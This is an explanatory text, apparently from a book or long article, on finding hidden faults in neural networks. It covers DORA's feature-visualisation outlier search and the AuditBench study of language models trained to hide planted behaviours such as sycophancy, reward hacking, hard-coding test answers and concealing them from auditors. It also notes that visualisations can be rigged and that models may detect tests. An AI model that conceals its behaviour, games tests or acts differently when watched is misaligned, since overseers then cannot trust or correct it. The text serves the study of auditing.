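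Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle is enough to match them, so the fish gets little weight. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and visible writing often helps with this. The label-free method CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to name neurons, so if many of a neuron's top images contain writing, the name may fit the writing instead of the feature that activates the neuron.

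### Images made to excite a neuron

If the available photographs may leave out the fault, a researcher can try to generate inputs from the network itself. Feature visualisation starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the image slightly to raise a chosen neuron's activation. The usual version also shifts, rotates and rescales the image between steps, which makes the result easier to recognise. The method needs no photographs, word list or image generator.

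*DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a version of CLIP whose training images are not public. For one neuron, the synthetic image suggests *Star Wars*. ImageNet contains no *Star Wars* pictures, so the neuron's top-activating ImageNet photographs show other things and would lead to a wrong name. CLIP-Dissect can sometimes name a concept absent from the images, but only if the word list includes it. In the *DORA* example, a person has to recognise the concept in the synthetic image, and the paper doesn't report testing the neuron on real *Star Wars* images.

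Looking at thousands of synthetic images is slow, so DORA searches for neurons that differ from the rest. For each neuron i, the researchers make a few images that activate it strongly, run them through the network, and record the average activation of every neuron in the layer as a vector rᵢ. The distance between two neurons is

d(i, j) = √((1 − cos(rᵢ, rⱼ)) / 2).

The distance between neurons i and j is 0 if the images made for i and for j affect the layer in the same proportions. A standard outlier detector then flags neurons that are far from their neighbours. This is meant to find neurons for artefacts, such as watermarks, which should lie far from neurons for animals and furniture.

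Bykov and colleagues tested this idea on a network they had trained on 200 classes of ordinary photographs and 10 classes of handwritten digits. They checked whether the output neurons for digits stood out. With the distance and detector they used in most of their later searches, the AUC was 0.87, but with other detectors it was as low as 0.61.

They then searched standard ImageNet networks. In ResNet-18, neuron 154 was one of the few outliers among 512 neurons, and its synthetic images resembled Chinese characters. To test whether it detected such characters, they added random ones to copies of ordinary photographs and measured how well the neuron distinguished the copies from the originals. Its AUC was 0.94, the highest in the layer. ImageNet has no class for watermarks, but other researchers had found that Chinese watermarks are common on its photographs of cartons. ResNet-18 also classified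 some of the synthetic images for neuron 154 and similar neurons as cartons. In another network, MobileNetV2, four of the 13 outliers also had synthetic images that resembled Chinese characters.

In a third network, DenseNet-121, the researchers found a neuron for Latin letters only when they raised the share of neurons treated as outliers from 1% to 3.5%. They also fine-tuned a copy of the network on chest X-rays. The neuron's AUC for detecting letters was 0.84 before fine-tuning and 0.81 afterwards, so the medical network still had a text detector learned from everyday photographs. An audit that used only X-rays without writing would have had little chance of finding it.

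DORA can flag a neuron that represents something rare but legitimate. Of the six outliers in CLIP, the strongest responded to white backgrounds, and the researchers could not conclude that the other five were undesirable. DORA may also miss an artefact that many neurons in a layer respond to, because none of those neurons is then unusual. Averaging the activations can blur a polysemantic neuron's different concepts. Any outlier that DORA does find needs further testing. The researchers had to go back to real photographs to show that neuron 154 detects characters, and they would have to measure the detector's effect on the network's answers to show that it does harm.

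The synthetic images themselves may also mislead. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) reports that networks process them largely along different paths from natural images. A synthetic image could therefore activate a neuron strongly along a path that natural images don't use, and suggest a concept that has little to do with the neuron's ordinary role. The same study shows that someone with access to a network can add a small circuit that makes its neurons' synthetic images show anything, such as the Mona Lisa, without changing the network's accuracy on ImageNet. If a developer might be hiding a fault, an auditor can't rely on these images alone.

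### Planted behaviours in language models

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's faults, so it is hard to tell how many an audit misses. Researchers therefore plant a fault and ask others to find it. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the designers wanted. Four teams that did not know the objective examined the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

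That result shows an audit can succeed, but a test of one model with one objective can't show which tools or inputs matter in general. The teams also couldn't repeat the exercise once they knew the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model from Meta, and replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can start afresh each time.

They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some models on example conversations and others on fictional documents that describe a model with the behaviour. They then trained every model not to admit the behaviour, using one of two methods. One method used only answers that hid the behaviour, and the other, which worked better, also penalised answers that revealed it. The agent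 questioned a model, with or without an extra tool, then made ten guesses at its behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

One tool was an SAE that Goodfire had trained for the original Llama model, so neither its latents nor their names came from the altered models. The agent could not choose the inputs. It received the latents active on 50 fixed, general prompts, such as a question about the model's goal. Before the agent received them, another model removed latents about grammar and dropped positions in the text where the active latents had no common theme.

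This can work even when the prompts don't bring out the behaviour. One group of models is sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. In the version trained on documents, with the weaker form of concealment, the agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 audits by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The active latents concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. Training on thousands of documents about a behaviour may leave traces in activations on unrelated text, as earlier work cited by Sheshadri and colleagues also found. A fault that arose by accident in ordinary training might leave fewer.

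Models with another behaviour give only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by chat alone, and none of the tools that read or change activations, including the SAE, improved its results. This is probably because a general question about the model's goals doesn't lead it to represent the user as an Anthropic researcher. Even if 50 randomly chosen prompts all lacked the trigger, that would rule out only triggers that occur in more than about 6% of prompts, and the prompts used here were not a random sample.

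Missing inputs don't explain every failure. Some models cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The SAE method found a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

### Prompts written for the audit

The most successful tools gave the agent more varied inputs. In each tool, a second language model writes 20 or 100 different situations, following the agent's hint if there is one, and the audited model continues all of them. In one version, the audited model continues plain text with no chat format. In another it writes the user's next message, and in a third it completes an answer that the tool has started.

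| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Generated texts to continue | 58.0% |
| Generated conversations, model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Generated questions with the start of an answer | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with inputs from the agent itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri, with its standard scenarios | 30.9% |

The audits in the fifth row use the same techniques as those in the three rows above it, so the gain comes mostly from generating many varied inputs. This is partly because the agent seldom used the techniques on its own. In two thirds of the audits where it could have asked the model to continue a text, it never did.

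Letting the model write the user's messages helped the agent find the planted favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. The messages often said that the user worked at Anthropic, because the model had seen such users in training, so nobody had to guess this trigger in advance. The agent then tried different employers and noticed the favouritism. With the weaker form of concealment, it succeeded in 15 of 16 audits for one way of planting the behaviour and 14 of 16 for the other.

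That approach depends on how much of its training data a model reproduces. Having the model continue plain text led to success in over 80% of audits for models trained on documents, which are themselves plain text. The gains were much smaller for models trained on conversations. For those that also had the stronger training to conceal their behaviour, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate was 22.2%. Each of the 56 models has one deliberately planted behaviour, which may make it easier to audit than a model whose faults arose gradually and in many places.

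Generated scenarios can also steer an audit towards the wrong faults. Petri, an automated auditing program, turns short descriptions into long conversations, and its 106 standard descriptions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. When an AI agent had Petri's transcripts, it more often found models that give in to users who are wrong (41 of 64 audits, against 17 by chat alone), but less often found models that withhold information to protect animals (37 of 64, against 60). In audits where the agent read summaries of the transcripts, it questioned the model directly only about a third as often as by chat alone. In half of those audits, it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that it hardly ever raised by chat alone. A set of scenarios is a probe dataset, and its base rates affect an AI agent's conclusions much as they affect a list of top-activating inputs.

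Generated prompts aren't a random sample of real use, so researchers can't use them to estimate how common a fault is, and the 3/n rule doesn't apply when none of them triggers the fault. They are better for discovering a trigger. A researcher can then estimate the trigger's base rate from real conversations.

The comparison with SAEs is not quite fair, because the SAE's prompts were fixed while the generated prompts varied. The SAE might have done better on the generated conversations, some of which contained the trigger. But the inputs are probably not the only problem. Another tool, which uses a separate language model to describe the activations in words, was given the same 50 prompts as the SAE. It found the scepticism about regulation in 14 of 16 audits, while the SAE found it in 8. Running the SAE on the generated prompts would show how much of its weakness comes from the inputs.

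Anthropic found that recent models can also recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Prompts written for an audit may therefore produce different activations from ordinary use, even when they contain the right trigger.
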